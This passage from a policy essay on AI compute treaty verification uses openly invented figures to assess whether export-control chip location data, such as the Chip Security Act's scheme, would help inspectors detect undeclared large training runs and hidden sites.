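The 95 per cent figure also assumes that the inspections and the power monitors fail independently. If there were a one-in-ten chance that an official had told the operator how to evade both, the detection probability would fall to about 86 per cent.

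### What the inspectors can conclude

With inspections, power monitors and a search for hidden sites, but no whistleblower programme, the inspectors could sign this conclusion:

> Inspectors would have had a 95 per cent chance of detecting an undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP completed within 30 days on registered chips. Up to 50,000 chips may be unregistered, and together they could complete such a run in about six days. The search for undeclared sites had a 50 per cent chance of finding one large enough to complete such a run in a month.

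The conclusion has to state the size of the run, because the chance of detecting a run depends on its size. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, the inspections' chance of detecting it would fall from 90 to 21 per cent. The conclusion also covers only undeclared work, so it wouldn't apply to one large run declared as ten small ones. Without records of the chips' past work, an operator could pause the job during inspections, leaving only the power monitors' 50 per cent chance of detecting it.

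The 95 per cent is the chance of detecting a run if there was one, not the chance that the country complied. Suppose analysts initially put the chance of a secret run at 10 per cent. If they were sure that any such run would use registered chips, a year without a confirmed violation should reduce their estimate to about 0.6 per cent. If they expected the state to use a hidden site, the estimate should fall only to about 5 per cent.

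### Adding export location data

Now suppose that exporters have enrolled four million of the country's chips in a location scheme and that the exporting government shares the results with the treaty verifier. In December, 3.88 million of those chips reply from within the country. All the new inputs are invented.

| Line | Without export data | With export data |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that proved their identity and replied from within the country | None | 3,880,000 |
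| Balance gap | 1,500 | 600 |
| Time to notice that 1,000 chips have gone | About three months | A few days |
| Measured use | 6.21 ± 0.02 × 10^28 FLOP | The same |
| Chance of detecting a run on registered chips | 95% | 95% |
| Allowance for unregistered chips | 50,000 | 39,100 |
| Chance of finding a hidden site | 50% | 50% |

The register improves most, because a signed reply that includes the chip's model makes it harder for an operator to pass off a B200 as an H100 and lets inspectors spend less time reading labels. The balance gap shrinks because 900 of the 1,500 missing chips reply from inside the country. Inspectors use the software's server records to find them in other declared facilities, where someone had moved them without updating the paperwork.

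The location scheme also gives earlier warning that chips have moved. Each monthly inspection has only a 26 per cent chance of including one of 1,000 missing chips, so inspectors would need three inspections to have a better than even chance of noticing. Daily location checks could show within days that 1,000 chips in one building had stopped replying. However, 120,000 enrolled chips do not reply in December anyway, including 72,000 spares in storerooms.

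Another 10,000 of the untraced chips in the sellers' records reply from a neighbouring country, where a distributor had resold them. These and the 900 chips found in other facilities reduce the allowance to 39,100. The estimates for smuggled chips and undeclared domestic chips stay the same, because a smuggler can disconnect a chip and the domestic chipmaker never enrolled any.

This reduction of more than a fifth barely affects the conclusion, because the remaining chips could finish a prohibited run in a little over seven days instead of six. Inspectors would have to bring the allowance below 9,600 chips to rule out even a month-long run outside the register.

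A reply shows only that a chip was on, so it doesn't improve the figure for measured use. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence also records how heavily chips are working and, according to Jacobs, how much memory bandwidth they use, how well the connections between them perform and short spikes in power. Those readings could help inspectors decide where to look, but a treaty verifier would have to treat them as operator declarations because the customer runs the program. The readings also wouldn't show which model the chips were training.

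### When the country being checked is the exporter

If the invented country were the United States, its export scheme would not enrol the five million chips at home. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), states that it does not direct the Commerce Department to apply the requirements to chips in the United States.

Export data could still help a foreign verifier indirectly, because a chip confirmed abroad can't also be at a hidden site at home. Suppose American companies have made 12 million chips, exported seven million and kept five million. If 6.7 million of the exported chips reply from abroad, no more than 5.3 million can be in the United States, ignoring any that have been scrapped. The verifier would then have to look for the other 300,000 exported chips, which would be enough for about 31 simultaneous month-long runs.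 This calculation requires full production records and depends on keys and replies that American companies could falsify if their government told them to.

An export scheme would also cover China poorly. Nvidia has stopped selling H200s there, as Eastland reported in December, so few newly enrolled chips would arrive legally. Smuggled chips can stay offline, and chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers are outside an American scheme. Scher and Thiergart suggest thinking of treaty verification as a problem between Washington and Beijing. On that view, export location data would be most complete in third countries such as Malaysia and least complete in the two countries whose compute the treaty would mainly limit.

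### The case for building on export mechanisms

Aarne and Petrie give perhaps the strongest argument for reuse. A treaty would begin with a census of existing chips, drawn from chipmakers' records and any government registers. They expect the census to cover a very high share of chips fairly easily, because a few multinational companies hold most of them in a limited number of large data centres and already have to keep records for export controls. They doubt it could ever be complete, since a government might press companies to falsify those records. But they think the unaccounted compute could become comparable to other marginal sources, such as gaming chips.

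Export controls have also given treaty drafters a working definition of an AI chip. Aarne and Petrie say that the definition the United States adopted in October 2023 appears to have covered the relevant chips, because buyers who had previously found legal ways around the rules turned to smuggling. They regard it as proof that regulators can write a definition that works, though they don't recommend copying it.

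Scher and Thiergart also see a political advantage in export controls, which concentrate AI chips in fewer countries and so reduce the number of governments whose participation a treaty would need. They treat locating chips as the first stage of verification and checking how owners use them as a later, harder stage. An agency that had spent several years tracing chips would know how often chips fail to respond, how owners explain these failures, and which records tend to be wrong.

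That experience may be easier to acquire than the chip industry has suggested. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the act's requirements, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it. The article reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, also found signal-based checks to be the cheapest option.

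Export policy could create a commercial reason to verify use. Baker and colleagues suggest that if governments could confirm how customers used exported chips, they could replace some bans on whole countries with narrower rules, and chipmakers could sell more. Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department recommend more flexible export rules for chips with security mechanisms. Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The chip would have to verify the licence before going online. Such a system would be more like the offline licences in some treaty proposals than a location check.

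### The case that the effort goes to the wrong quantity

Several of these researchers' findings support a case against relying on export location checks for a treaty, though none of the researchers opposes the checks. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that successful verification depends on finding hidden capacity, because otherwise inspectors monitor only the compute that states choose to show them. They also find that treaty proposals deal more with controlling known facilities than with finding hidden ones. Export location checks add more information about known chips.

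Hardware built for export controls may also be too weak for a treaty. Aarne and Petrie argue that commercial security features usually have to withstand less determined attackers, that chip companies compromise on testing to release products quickly, and that buyers have trouble judging how secure the products are. An export agency can use a mechanism that only its own government trusts, but treaty parties need one that rivals trust too. To show why rivals might be suspicious, Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rival blocs could each supply a security processor and that the chip could lock down if the two disagreed. The Chip Security Act does not require any such arrangement.

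The bill's history suggests that interest in where chips are can displace interest in how they are used. Huizenga's June 2026 text doesn't mention the study of workload verification that the 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress would have required. The Commerce Department would instead study ways to prevent tampering, along with any other method it considered appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation". Officials could study workload verification under that wording, but they wouldn't have to. By 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text, and Eastland's report of minimal changes doesn't establish whether they restored the study.

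The case for reusing export records is stronger than the case for reusing export hardware. Inspectors can check a list of chips against a physical count and correct it, whereas an undetected flaw in the keys could make the replies of millions of chips unreliable at once. Good records would make the first register quicker and cheaper to build. But in the worked statement they don't raise the 50 per cent chance of finding a hidden site, so governments shouldn't count spending on location checks as spending on finding hidden sites.

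### Changes that would make export data useful for totals

A few additions would make export records much more useful to a treaty verifier. An agency should keep a dated record of every chip that fails to reply and any explanation it later receives. Huizenga's text would allow, but not require, a rule that companies report when, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still can't confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted. If 14,500 chips in neighbouring countries stopped replying and nobody found them, the verifier would have some evidence for the smuggling line in the invented country's statement.

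The agency should also record how many chips of each type exporters have sold to a country and how many they have enrolled. Without those figures, it couldn't tell whether 3.88 million replies represent nearly all of the country's chips or only half. Huizenga's text would let requirements vary by region and company, so the record should show whether an audit, a company's attestation or a signed reply supports each entry.

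Each entry should identify a single chip and its exact model. The proposed government record would include the location and current user of each "covered integrated circuit product", a term that includes whole computers. One entry could therefore cover a server with eight chips, and the record as described wouldn't have to include the model, so a verifier couldn't calculate capacity from it.

Retired chips need to be accounted for as carefully as sold ones. Aarne and Petrie propose sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. Under Huizenga's text, a company that relies on attestations would have to show that it controls the repair and disposal of its chips, so some of the records needed may exist already. They would help a treaty only if they identified each chip disposed of and the date of its disposal.

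Aarne and Petrie would also have their devices log when they are on and off, and have owners explain any time off, because someone might switch off a device to tamper with it. These logs would also help verify how much compute a country has used. If trustworthy logs showed that 500,000 of the invented country's chips had been off all year, inspectors could lower the ceiling on its compute use by 10 per cent.

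The bill wouldn't stop American companies from voluntarily enrolling chips located in the United States. A treaty would have to make enrolment compulsory for every party and give the verifier access to the records, because a rival is unlikely to accept a national total compiled by the country being inspected.
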